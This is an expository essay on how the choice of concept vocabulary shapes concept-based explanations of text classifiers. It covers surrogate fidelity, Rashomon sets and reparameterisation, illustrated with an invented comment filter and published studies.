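# How the Choice of Concepts Shapes the Explanation of a Text Model

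## How a text model is explained with a list of concepts

A text classifier takes a piece of writing and returns a label or a number, such as "spam" or "not spam", a star rating, or a score for how hateful a comment is. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute each decision from millions or billions of internal numbers, none of which corresponds in any obvious way to a reason. Moderators, auditors and people whose comments were removed often want a reason. One common way to provide it is a concept-based explanation, a short list of properties in plain language, each with a number for its importance. The idea became popular in image classification, and several groups have since built versions for text.

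A concept is a property of a text that people can name in words and score for each text. For example, a comment scores 1 on "insults a person" if it insults someone and 0 if it does not. Some systems use more levels. *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) gives a restaurant review +1 on "menu variety" if it praises the choice of dishes, −1 if it complains about the choice, and 0 if it is unclear or does not mention it. The concept vocabulary, or concept set, is the full list of concepts available to an explanation. A property missing from the vocabulary cannot appear in the explanation, however much it affects the classifier's output.

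Once somebody has chosen the vocabulary, the rest is bookkeeping and a little statistics. People, or a language model, score every text in a collection on every concept, so that each text becomes a row of numbers. A fitting procedure then looks for a formula of this shape:

predicted score = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ

Here c₁ is the text's score on the first concept, c₂ its score on the second, and so on; b is a constant. Each w is a concept weight, which is how much a concept adds to the predicted score when the other concepts stay fixed. Least squares, the standard procedure for numerical targets, picks the weights that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predictions and targets. For yes-or-no labels, logistic regression fits the weights instead and converts the sum into a probability. The largest weights then become the explanation.

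The formula is transparent, but the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the step from the text to the concept scores is as opaque as whatever does the scoring. The scores can also be poor. Ludan and colleagues had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, score the concepts, and then asked students to score some of the same texts by hand. The median correlation between GPT-4's scores and the students' was 0.814 on restaurant reviews but 0.317 on fake news, partly because the fake news list contained concepts such as "Fact Checking", which GPT-4 scored with no outside source to check against. The formula doesn't show which concepts were badly scored, since their weights also appear as numbers beside plain-language names.

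### A comment filter with two concepts

An invented example will serve throughout. A website runs a model that scores comments for removal. The score is 2 × "insults a person" + 1 × "uses profanity", each concept counts as 1 or 0, and the model removes a comment at 2 points or more. Three comments, scored by hand:

| Comment | Insults a person | Uses profanity | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
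| "You are an idiot." | 1 | 0 | 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 | removed |
| "The damn bus was late again." | 0 | 1 | 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 | stays |
| "Shut up, you damn fool." | 1 | 1 | 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 | removed |

The weights in this model are known because the example stipulates them, which is never the case when explaining a real neural network. Even here, scoring takes judgement. The sentence "only an idiot would park there" scores 2 or 0, depending on whether it counts as insulting somebody under the scorer's instructions.

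Profanity raises a comment's score by a point but never changes what happens to the comment, because an insult reaches the threshold on its own and profanity does not.

### Where the list comes from

The list of concepts must be chosen before the weights can be calculated. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), who work on images, call this choice an open challenge in *Caption Bottleneck Models*. They note that existing lists come from costly expert annotation or from language models that receive only the names of the classes. The text systems below automate the choice in different ways. All of them build a concept bottleneck model, which first scores the concepts and then predicts the label from those scores alone.

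Text Bottleneck Models, a system by Ludan and colleagues, starts with an empty list of concepts and, in most experiments, 250 labelled texts. In each round, the program collects texts that look alike under the current concepts but that the model gets wrong. For example, if the list holds only "atmosphere" and "food quality", a three-star review that praises both but complains of a short menu gets the same scores as a five-star review that praises everything. GPT-4 receives these texts, a description of the dataset, the current concepts and a few sample concepts from other tasks, and writes a new concept that might separate the texts, here "menu variety". A second prompt repairs the wording. The concept stays if it improves prediction on 100 training texts by more than a set threshold, and the list is final after 30 rounds. Five runs on the same restaurant data gave lists that overlapped but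 were not identical, with mean squared errors between 0.29 and 0.48 on the star rating. Food, service, ambiance, menu variety and the reviewer's expectations appeared in most runs, and Ludan and colleagues conclude that the method finds the important concepts consistently. That seems fair for the core of the list, but all the runs used the same data, prompt and GPT-4, so the overlap could come from the reviews themselves or from how GPT-4 tends to describe reviews.

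CB-LLM, introduced in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024), gets its whole list of concepts before training starts, without using the model being trained. For each class, the researchers gave ChatGPT four features of their own, such as "Uninteresting cinematography" for negative film reviews. They then asked for 100 more per class for film reviews and 50 more per class for news topics. The length of the list therefore depends on the request. Two classes of film review with 104 features each make 208 concepts, and four news topics with 54 each make 216. A sentence-embedding model then turns each concept and each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and the concept's score for that text is the dot product of the two lists. A correction step sets to zero the score of every concept that ChatGPT listed for a class other than the text's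 true one. The labels therefore help to set the scores, which can cause leakage, where a concept's score carries information about the label beyond what the concept's name means. Finally, the researchers train a layer of the network to reproduce the scores and fit a linear layer on top.

*Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) presents CT-CBM, a method that draws its candidate concepts from the texts themselves. A small language model names the topics in each text, and a clustering program groups names with similar meanings, so that "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature" end up under "supernatural entities". The method ranks the candidates by how much they matter to an existing classifier and how reliably a simple test can detect them in that classifier's internal representation, then adds them to the bottleneck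 in batches. It also trains a second version of the bottleneck with an extra, uninterpretable layer that can use information the concepts miss. When the version without this layer performs at least 95% as well as the version with it, the list counts as complete and the extra layer is removed.

"Complete" here means sufficient for predicting the labels, and many different lists can be sufficient. On AG News, a collection of news stories in four topics, the original classifier (the BERT language model, adapted to the task) was right 91.0% of the time. Bhan and colleagues matched it with 12 concepts, at 91.1%. With a rival method they ran for comparison, 100 concepts also gave 91.1%, and 141 gave 90.3%. Models this close in error belong to a Rashomon set, which contains all models of a given kind whose error is within a small tolerance of the best one found. The stopping rule ended the list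 at 12 concepts because they were enough to predict the labels, which does not establish that the original classifier relied on them.

The model under study can also propose its own concepts instead of being given them. In the method described in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026), the language model makes the predictions and then names the concepts that distinguish its predicted classes. Across three models, the concepts converged on structured synthetic tasks and diverged on natural text. The divergence may reflect real differences in how the models classify. It may also reflect differences in how they describe classifying, since a model's account of its own decisions is itself an output and may not describe them accurately. In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) raise the related concern that automatically generated names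 in general can sound plausible even when the evidence for them is weak.

### What the weights describe

The same list of concepts, with the same scores, can be used in three calculations to answer different questions. The calculations differ in what the formula is fitted to predict and in whether anyone then uses the fitted formula to make decisions.

Suppose the website's comment filter is a black box, a model whose outputs anyone can collect but whose workings nobody can read. An auditor runs thousands of comments through it, scores them on a vocabulary, and fits a formula to the filter's outputs. This formula is a surrogate, a simple model that imitates another model in order to explain it. The filter is unchanged and may contain nothing that corresponds to the auditor's concepts. Ranjbar and colleagues point out that with any concept method applied after training, a concept may describe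 a model's behaviour well without being a variable the model uses. A surrogate can be a weighted sum or a set of rules with exceptions. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) uses such rules to explain language models that judge whether a prompt is harmful. One judge flagged a cook's question about cutting the heads off fish. The explanation lists "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery" as grounds for the verdict, and the culinary context as a ground against it. A separate language model proposed these phrases, because judges of this kind can often return only a verdict. A later step kept only the phrases that matched words with a large influence on the judge.

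A bottleneck model can be explained without a second model that imitates it, because its own formula makes the prediction. When Sun and colleagues deleted the concept "Overpriced" from their classifier of Yelp reviews, 2,726 test reviews switched from negative to positive, and a separate language model found a complaint about price in 79% of them. The weights describe how the bottleneck model decides, but not how any earlier model it replaced did. For example, CT-CBM uses the internals of an existing classifier to pick concepts, but it trains the new layers on the true labels. Bhan and colleagues report its accuracy, concept detection and list length rather than its agreement with the old classifier, so it would be a mistake to read its weights as the old classifier's reasons.

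The target can also be labels that people produced, with no model to explain. If the website fits the formula to its moderators' past decisions, the weight on "insults a person" describes those decisions. Ludan and colleagues used their system this way on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Their list came to include concepts about only one sentence of the pair. Such concepts should be useless for the task, and their presence points to a known flaw in the dataset, whose labels are partly predictable from one sentence alone.

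### Accuracy and fidelity

These targets have two measures of success. Accuracy is how often predictions match the true labels, and fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match those of the model it explains.

In an example with ten comments, the moderators' decisions are the true labels. Five of the comments contain an insult, and the invented filter removes all five. The moderators remove four of them and leave up the fifth, a joke between friends. They also remove a comment that gives out a stranger's home address, which the filter leaves up because it contains neither an insult nor profanity. The filter and the moderators both leave up the other four comments. The filter's accuracy is 8 out of 10.

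One candidate explanation of the filter has a single rule, which is to remove a comment if it insults a person. It matches the filter on all ten comments and the moderators on eight, so its fidelity is 100% and its accuracy is 80%. A second explanation removes a comment if either of two concepts applies, "insults a person in earnest" or "reveals private information". It matches the moderators on all ten comments and the filter on eight. It would make a better filter, but it is a worse explanation of this one because it includes a privacy rule that the filter does not use.

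Two yes-or-no classifiers can be equally accurate and still often disagree. If each is right on 80% of texts but they make their mistakes on different texts, they agree on only 60%. Gajcin and colleagues summarised the behaviour of the harm judge Granite Guardian with their own concept rules and with an older method that fits rules to individual words. On the XSTest dataset, both summaries had a performance loss of 0.0, but fidelity was 0.74 for the concept rules and 0.52 for the word rules.

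Papers measure fidelity in different ways. *Explaining Black-box Models for Biomedical Text Classification* (2020) measures how well an explanation method reproduces the labels a classifier assigns. On one dataset, the classifier BioBERT had an accuracy of 0.917, and LIME, which fits a small surrogate around each text, had a fidelity to BioBERT of 0.849. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses R², the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the surrogate's predictions account for, and computes it only on artificial variants of the text being explained. A high R² is therefore evidence about the model's behaviour only near that text.

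High fidelity also does not guarantee that a surrogate gives the model's reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tests open language models as stand-ins for closed ones, a different use of surrogates from the linear formulas here. It finds that a stand-in can match a model's predictions without matching its attributions, the credit that each part of the input gets for the output. The same problem can arise with the comment filter. An auditor who fits a formula to the filter's scores with the right two concepts recovers a weight of 2 on "insults a person" and 1 on "uses profanity". An auditor who can see only whether each comment stayed up fits the same concepts to removal, coded as 1, and survival, coded as 0, and gets weights of 1 and 0. Both formulas match their targets perfectly, but only the first shows that the filter penalises profanity.

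## When two explanations of one model conflict

Since equally accurate classifiers can disagree on many texts, two explanations that predict equally well need not describe the same behaviour. The error rates do limit how often two classifiers can disagree. Suppose each of two yes-or-no classifiers is right on 90 of 100 comments. Wherever they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, since there are only two possible answers. Together they make 20 mistakes, so they can disagree on at most 20 comments. They reach that limit if they never make the same mistake. Each comment that both get wrong lowers the number of disagreements by two, so classifiers that make the same ten mistakes agree on everything. In general:

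share of texts on which they disagree = e₁ + e₂ − 2m

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates, and m is the share of texts that both classifiers get wrong.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, bound how often two classifiers with similar error rates can disagree. If the best classifier has error rate e and a competitor's error is at most ε higher, the two disagree on at most 2e + ε of the cases. One of their examples reaches this limit with 100 points in four groups of 25, arranged so that no straight line separates the two labels, and four linear classifiers that each get one group wrong. Any two disagree on 50 points, twice their error rate of 25%. Disagreement on real data can be well below the limit. On records of whether people were arrested again, the best linear classifier had an error of 32.7%, so a competitor within one percentage point could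 in principle have disagreed with it on 66.4% of people. The largest disagreement Marx and colleagues found was 17%. Still, for 44% of people, at least one competitor within that margin gave a different prediction.

The same arithmetic applies to surrogates, with fidelity in place of accuracy. Two surrogates that each match 95% of the comment filter's decisions can differ from each other on at most 10% of the comments. If both match the filter on every comment in a collection, they agree on all of them, but they may differ on comments outside it.

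### The Rashomon set

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named this situation the "Rashomon Effect" after a Japanese film in which four witnesses to an incident report the same facts but tell very different stories about them. He used the term for cases where many different equations have about the same, lowest error. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for an equation, and usually many of the resulting equations come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman wrote out three such equations, and only one variable appears in more than one of them. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data from different random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

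Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the Rashomon set formally:

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f_ref) + ε }

F is the class of models being considered, for example all weighted sums of a given list of concepts. L(f) is the expected error of model f, f_ref is a reference model that performs well, and ε is the tolerance. In practice, researchers estimate the errors from a sample. No general rule sets ε, and *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) treats it as a choice that depends on the application.

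In content moderation, the choice among these models can affect many decisions. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained the same toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed. They kept the 35 versions whose error was close enough to that of a published reference model. Across their experiments, which included a second classifier, about 30% of texts received conflicting labels from at least two versions. A typical pair of versions would disagree on at most that share of texts. The versions sometimes disagreed even where the human annotators were unanimous. The classifiers were small by today's standards, so the percentage may not carry over to newer ones.

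A Rashomon set therefore covers many models that fit one dataset, whereas two explanations of the comment filter describe one model in different vocabularies. The set contains functions, so two formulas in different vocabularies are the same function if they give every text the same score. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) makes this choice explicitly by treating models as identical if they reach the same predictions, even by different routes. In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count errors on the concepts as well as on the label, but they also keep the list of concepts fixed.

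The idea can still help with a single black box if we use its outputs as the labels. Fisher and colleagues did this for COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They considered a broad class of models that predict the score and calculated the least and the most that a well-performing model in the class could rely on race and sex. They measured reliance by scrambling a variable and dividing the model's error afterwards by its error before, so 1 means no reliance and 2 means that the error doubles. They concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies are probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion depends on the assumption that at least one well-performing model in the class relies on these variables as much as COMPAS does. The method gives a range where a single surrogate would give one number, but the range is for one list of variables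 and does not show what would happen under another.

### The same formula in another vocabulary

Some changes of vocabulary alter every weight and no prediction. Let c be the list of a text's concept scores and w the list of weights, so that the predicted score is b + w·c, where w·c is the sum of each weight times its concept score. Somebody now introduces new concepts whose scores are d = Ac, where A is a square table of numbers that states how to mix each new concept from the old ones. If A is invertible, anyone can recover the old scores exactly from the new ones, as c = A⁻¹d. Substituting this into the formula gives

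b + w·c = b + w·(A⁻¹d) = b + v·d, with v = (A⁻¹)ᵀw

The new weights v generally differ from w, but every text keeps its score.

The comment filter shows how large the change can be. Its score is 2 × "insults a person" + 1 × "uses profanity". An auditor who prefers to count violations might use a different list, "number of rule-breaking features" and "uses profanity", where the number is insult plus profanity. Mixtures of this kind are quite ordinary. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), which builds models whose output is a weighted sum of interpretable features, lists sums over groups of inputs among the features a designer might choose. Since the number is insult + profanity, insult is number − profanity, and so:

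2 × insult + 1 × profanity
= 2 × (number − profanity) + 1 × profanity
= 2 × number − 1 × profanity

The weight on "uses profanity" has gone from +1 to −1. The scores are the same as before:

| Comment | Number of rule-breaking features | Uses profanity | 2 × number − 1 × profanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are an idiot." | 1 | 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| "The damn bus was late again." | 1 | 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
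| "Shut up, you damn fool." | 2 | 1 | 4 − 1 = 3 |

Both weights are correct, because a concept weight describes what happens when the other concepts in its own list stay fixed. In the original list, the other concept is "insults a person". If a comment gains a swear word and its insults don't change, its score rises by 1. In the new list, the other concept is the number of rule-breaking features. A comment can only gain profanity and keep the same number if it loses an insult, which swaps 2 points for 1 and lowers the score by 1. The weight of −1 therefore compares comments with exactly one rule-breaking feature, such as the one about the bus and "You are an idiot." When a comment has none or two, the number already determines whether it contains profanity, so there is nothing to compare.

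The new weight on profanity is always its old weight minus the weight on insults. If the filter gave 1 point each for profanity and insults, the new weight on profanity would be 0, and profanity would seem irrelevant even though the filter penalises it.

The equivalence is exact only if the scores in the new list are mixtures of those in the old one. If a language model scores "number of rule-breaking features" directly from the text and includes spam links in the count, this no longer holds. Many fitting procedures also penalise large weights to keep the formula simple. This penalty can affect the two lists differently, so the fitted formulas may differ slightly even when both lists contain the same information.

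### Four kinds of difference

When two auditors present different weights for one model, they should first rule out chance. SHAP, a popular method, uses random sampling to divide the credit for a single prediction among the inputs. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran it twice on the same trained model and the same loan application, and the two lists of the three most important factors had nothing in common. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) compared explanations of similarly accurate models on five tabular datasets. Agreement grew with the number of examples, and explanations from fewer than 128 examples varied widely. Neither experiment used concepts scored from text, but weights fitted to a few hundred comments could vary in the same way, and an auditor can check by refitting them on different samples.

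Differences that remain after this check can arise in four ways.

The two explanations may be restatements of each other, as with the sign flip above. In an even simpler case, replacing "insults a person" with "contains no insult" changes the formula to 2 − 2 × "contains no insult" + 1 × "uses profanity", which gives the same scores.

One explanation may be coarser than the other. An auditor could split "insults a person" into "insults someone's intelligence" and "insults someone's appearance". In the invented filter every insult adds 2 points, so both parts get a weight of 2 and the coarse version is just as accurate, provided no comment contains both kinds. If a filter instead added 3 points for insults to intelligence and 1 for insults to appearance, and the two kinds were equally common, a fit with the coarse concept would give it a weight of 2. That is the correct average, but it doesn't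 match any individual insult. The two versions are compatible as long as nobody reads the average as a rule for individual comments. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026), on systems meant to do scientific research, points out that a high-level regularity can remain valid after its proposed lower-level mechanism fails. Likewise, insults would still raise the score if the split by intelligence and appearance turned out to be wrong.

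Two explanations may also be parts of a larger one. If one auditor reports that insults add 2 points and another reports that profanity adds 1, both can be right, and the joint formula contains both weights, provided that insults and profanity occur independently in the comments. If they tend to occur together, each auditor's list omits a confounder, and the separate weights will not match those in the joint formula.

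Partial accounts can also come from different ideas of what an explanation should contain. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a hypothetical sentiment model that gives a score of 0.7 to a film review containing the words "good" and "nice". One can argue that only "nice" matters for this score, since "good" would have accounted for a score of 0.6. A method that shares credit among all the words would also give some to "good". The thesis treats both views as valid. They describe the same model, and someone who knew the model would expect the same score for any review under either view.

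The remaining pairs are true rivals, explanations that describe the same outputs of the same model at the same level of detail and cannot both be right. For example, a third auditor might propose that the comment filter's score is 2 × "says 'you'" + 1 × "uses profanity". This formula gives the three comments in the table 2, 1 and 3 points, as the filter does. But no mixture of "says 'you'" and "uses profanity" equals "insults a person", so this formula isn't a restatement of the other one, and the two formulas give different scores to "You are a saint."

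### Testing for conflict with edited texts

The saint example suggests a general test. Two explanations conflict if they predict different model outputs for the same edited text. An auditor edits a text, scores the edited version on both vocabularies, and puts each set of scores through its own formula to get the two predictions. Running the model on the edited text then shows which prediction was right, if either was.

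Edited texts are necessary because agreement on existing texts is weak evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that when several explanations fit the observed data equally well, their implications for unseen data can differ arbitrarily. *Discovery Foundation Models* similarly says that scientific hypotheses are useful as alternatives only if they disagree under at least one relevant condition. It adds that a new label is not useful if it leaves every possible action unchanged.

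The test shows no conflict between the filter's original and restated formulas. Deleting "damn" from "Shut up, you damn fool" lowers the score from 3 to 2 under both. In the restated formula, profanity falls from 1 to 0, which raises the score by one point, but the number of rule-breaking features also falls from 2 to 1, which lowers it by two. Anyone who looked only at the −1 weight on profanity would wrongly expect the deletion to raise the score, because they would miss the change in the number of rule-breaking features.

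Both formulas receive the same edited text, so the auditor doesn't have to change one concept while keeping all the others fixed, which is often impossible in natural language. This makes the test easier to run than estimating a causal concept effect, which requires a causal model of how the concepts in a text depend on one another.

For the test to work, both explanations must predict the same kind of output. The auditor who fitted the filter's scores got weights of 2 and 1, and the auditor who saw only its decisions got 1 and 0. The first formula predicts points and the second predicts removal, so the different weights don't show a conflict. Applying the 2-point threshold to the first formula makes the two agree on every possible comment. To count as a conflict, the predictions must also differ by more than the surrogates' usual error. If both surrogates typically miss the filter's score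 by 0.3, predictions of 1.9 and 2.1 for the same comment are no reason to call them rivals.

Explanations can arguably conflict even if they agree on every input. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) count two explanations of a network's internal workings as incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and searched it exhaustively. They found 85 sub-networks that each reproduced the behaviour perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per sub-network. The edited-text test would find no conflict among these interpretations, because they all give the same answers.

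This is no loss for a surrogate of a black box, because a formula fitted to outputs is evidence only about outputs. It matters more for a bottleneck model, where people can correct the concept scores by hand. Suppose the website ran the filter as a bottleneck, and a moderator decided that "damn" is too mild to count as profanity. The comment about the bus has 1 point under either formula. If the moderator changes its "uses profanity" score to 0, the original formula drops to 0 points. The restated formula rises to 2, because the number of rule-breaking features is still 1, and the website removes the comment. To get the right result, the moderator would have to correct that number too. The two formulas describe the filter's responses to comments equally well, but they can give different results when someone corrects a score.

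### Concepts that no observed text separates

The test is hardest to apply when two concepts always occur together. Suppose an auditor has 5,000 comments, and the ones that insult a person are exactly the ones that say "you". The two concepts then have identical scores on every comment. If the auditor puts both in the list, the data determine only the sum of their weights. Weights of 2 and 0, 0 and 2, 1 and 1, or 5 and −3 all fit perfectly, so least squares does not favor any of them. Some programs drop one of the two concepts and others split the weight evenly, so the published weights depend on the software. Adding more comments in which the two concepts always occur together would not determine the separate weights.

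The formulas still conflict, because they predict different scores for comments that the collection lacks, and the auditor can write such comments. For "You are a saint", the formula with all the weight on insults predicts 0 points, the one with all the weight on "you" predicts 2, and the even split predicts 1. For "The mayor is an idiot", the predictions are 2, 0 and 1. The invented filter gives 0 and 2, so the weight belongs on insults. If the auditor has only a log of past decisions and cannot submit new comments, the formulas still conflict, but the auditor cannot determine which is right. The auditor could then report that the two concepts together add 2 points, which holds in every formula, and leave the split open.

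No edit to a text can separate two concepts that mean the same thing. "Insults a person" and "is insulting towards somebody" will have the same scores on any text if the scorers understand both phrases alike, so moving weight between them only restates the explanation. Other concepts can be separated, but only by very strange texts. An auditor can submit the word "you" forty times in a row, but the filter may respond to the oddity of the comment as much as to the word. The result of the test therefore depends on which texts the auditor counts. For a comment filter, a reasonable choice is anything that somebody might post. That includes some strange texts, since people who want to get an insult past the filter will misspell it, space out its letters or hide it in a compliment.

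## What happens when the vocabulary is changed

The direct way to test how much an explanation depends on its vocabulary is to explain one model several times with different lists of concepts and compare the results. Studies often depart from this design. Some explain the same model each time but change the data along with the concepts. Others keep only the training labels fixed and build a new model each time, so differences between the explanations may reflect real differences between the models.

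### One scene classifier, two sets of concepts

An early comparison comes from image classification. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used two collections of photographs to explain the same neural network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The collections were ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103, and people had labelled the objects and their parts in both.

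They first fitted a weighted sum of concepts to the network's predictions, much as an auditor would do for the comment filter, with a penalty that kept the list short. For ten randomly chosen scenes, they then compared the concepts with the largest weights. Three of the ten:

| Scene | Top concepts with ADE20k | Top concepts with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
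| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |

Someone who read only the Pascal explanation would not guess that the network had anything to do with hockey. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the explanations differ because the photographs in the two datasets show different things. For example, 12.0% of the Pascal images contain a dog, compared with 0.5% of the ADE20k images, which may be why "dog" is one of the concepts used to explain corn fields.

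Another method labels single neurons with the concept that activates them most. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different labels from the two collections. One neuron was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Other pairs of labels differed only in detail, such as "plant" and "potted plant".

A third method represents each concept as a direction in the network's internal space. For 32 concepts labelled in both collections, Ramaswamy and colleagues computed one direction from each collection and measured how similar the two were. A similarity of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The average was 0.078, even though the directions detected their concepts reasonably well. The concept names were identical, so the difference must come from the photographs rather than the vocabulary.

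The hockey example is limited because switching from ADE20k to Pascal changes both the list of concepts and the sample of images, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. An auditor of the comment filter would face the same problem after moving from a sports forum to a parenting forum, since the new comments would suggest new concepts and change how often the old ones occur. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using images that resemble those the explained model was trained on. That seems sensible, though an auditor without access to the training data can only guess how close the resemblance is.

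### Concepts that are too hard and lists that are too long

Ramaswamy and colleagues also examined which concepts belong in a list. One of their explanations accounts for the class "bathroom" with toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. If the network recognises bathrooms this way, it must be able to recognise these objects. To test how easily the concepts could be learned, the researchers trained simple linear models to detect them from the features of an image network. All five were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself, and concepts were generally harder to learn than classes on both datasets they tested. They conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn, which they call a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation.

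The comparison somewhat disadvantages the concepts, because their features came from a network trained on general photographs, while the scene scores came from a network trained to recognise exactly those scenes. The gap might shrink if both had the same advantage. The worry still applies to text, though. If "is sarcastic" is much harder to detect in a comment than whether the filter will remove it, a large weight on sarcasm probably reflects something else that tends to occur with sarcasm.

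People also find it harder to recognise concepts when the list is longer. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online, showed them explanations with different numbers of concepts and asked them to pick out the concepts in images. Participants recognised 71.7% of the concepts in an image when the list had 8 entries and 56.8% when it had 32. Most preferred lists of no more than 32. Even with 8 concepts, people predicted the network's output correctly only 64.8% of the time, against 60.0% for people who saw example images instead, and individual results varied so widely that the difference means little.

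A limit of about 32 concepts would rule out many existing vocabularies. The CB-LLM system, for instance, uses 208 concepts for film reviews. Anyone who shortens such a list to 32 has to choose which concepts to keep, and many different sets of 32 may predict about equally well.

### Three judges and five sets of features

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, explained the same three language models with five different sets of 32 features. The models, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, read two responses to the same prompt and chose the better one. The researchers recorded each model's choices on 27,734 pairs of responses, then built the feature sets to predict those choices.

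Each of these features began as an unnamed numerical axis along which two responses can differ, computed from embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the texts. To name a feature, GPT-5.1 read the five pairs of responses with the highest absolute scores on it and wrote a description. A smaller model then read 100 other pairs with strong scores and chose the response in each that better fitted the description. The feature counted as describable if these choices matched its scores more closely than chance would allow.

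The same judge's choices can yield a list of four concepts or a list of eighteen, depending on which features are used to explain them. Two sets of features predicted GPT-5.1's choices with scores of 0.63 and 0.61, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The first set came from principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the axes along which the pairs vary most, and 4 of its 32 features were describable. The second came from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each pair with only a few active features, and 18 of its features were describable.

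Wedgwood and colleagues count the describable features but do not compare what the sets contain. The four concepts could all be among the eighteen, which would make the shorter list just incomplete. A score of 0.61 or 0.63 is not far above guessing, so both lists leave out most of what decides the judge's choices. Two other sets, taken from a network trained to predict the choices, scored at least 0.81 for every judge, but at most 6 of their features were describable. These sets also drew on the prompt and on more complicated combinations of the numbers, so they did not predict better simply because the researchers dropped the requirement that features be describable. Even so, an auditor who insists on plain-language concepts here would get a much less faithful account.

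Several of the 18 describable features concern refusing requests, and they give different impressions of GPT-5.1. On fulfilling a potentially sensitive request, GPT-5.1's preferences were close to those of human raters, while Claude's preference for such responses was about four percentage points weaker than the humans'. On fulfilling an inappropriate or harmful request, both GPT-5.1 and Claude were about six points below the humans. A reader who saw only the "sensitive" feature might conclude that GPT-5.1 treats refusals much as people do, while a reader who saw only the "harmful" feature might conclude that it favours them more than people do. Both can be true, since GPT-5.1 and people may draw the line between sensitive and harmful requests in different places. Using the single concept "refuses a request" would hide any such difference.

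Wedgwood and colleagues also ran an experiment on text similar to the one with the two photograph collections. They analysed GPT-5.1 again on questions from two Reddit forums, one about academia and one about legal problems, and found features separately for each. On the academic questions, many of the features were about how long and formal the answers were, and GPT-5.1 preferred longer and more formal answers than Reddit users did. On the legal questions, the features included whether an answer recommends lawsuits, surveillance technology or calling the police, and GPT-5.1 was more cautious than the users. GPT-5.1 was the judge each time, but the three collections of text led to rather different accounts of it. These accounts are compatible because each describes the judge on its own kind of text. As with the photographs, the experiment does not separate the effect of the new concepts from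 that of the new texts.

### The same labels with different models

Other studies keep the labels fixed and vary the model. Feng and colleagues trained ten bottleneck models together on the same images, labels and list of concepts. They kept label error and concept error each within about 1.5 percentage points of a reference model's, and added a training term that rewarded the models for scoring concepts differently from one another.

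The ten resulting models had about the same accuracy but relied on different concepts. In the animal dataset, one model recognised beavers mainly by what they lack, such as the ability to fly, stripes and a desert habitat. Another gave weight to chewing teeth and small size. Across the ten models, 59 different concepts appeared in at least one model's top ten. Without the reward for diversity, the total was still 43 for models trained from different random starting points. The 43 is better evidence of how much models ordinarily vary, because the 59 came from deliberately pushing them apart.

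Each explanation may be correct for its own model, but the differences between them can still matter. On a dataset of faces, the gap in true positive rates between two groups of people ranged from 0.001 to 0.059 across ten models of comparable accuracy. Feng and colleagues see this as an opportunity, since a developer can pick the fairest model without losing accuracy, but they acknowledge that it also makes cherry-picking easier. A company could choose the model whose concepts look best to a regulator.

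Text studies of this kind often use preference data, in which a person has chosen between two responses. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for turning such choices into a short list of principles, called a constitution. A language model reads pairs of responses and the choices people made, then proposes principles that would justify them, for example "select the more polite output". A clustering step merges similar proposals. The language model then applies each remaining principle to the data, and the program keeps the ones that agree with the choices most often. In the terms used for the comment filter, the principles are concepts, but they explain people's decisions rather than a model's.

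Findeis and colleagues tested the method on small datasets, each made from three known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs or lemon to raspberry ice cream. The principles it recovered often matched the rules closely. For real choices they expected no single answer, and they call a constitution a "lossy", non-unique compression of the data.

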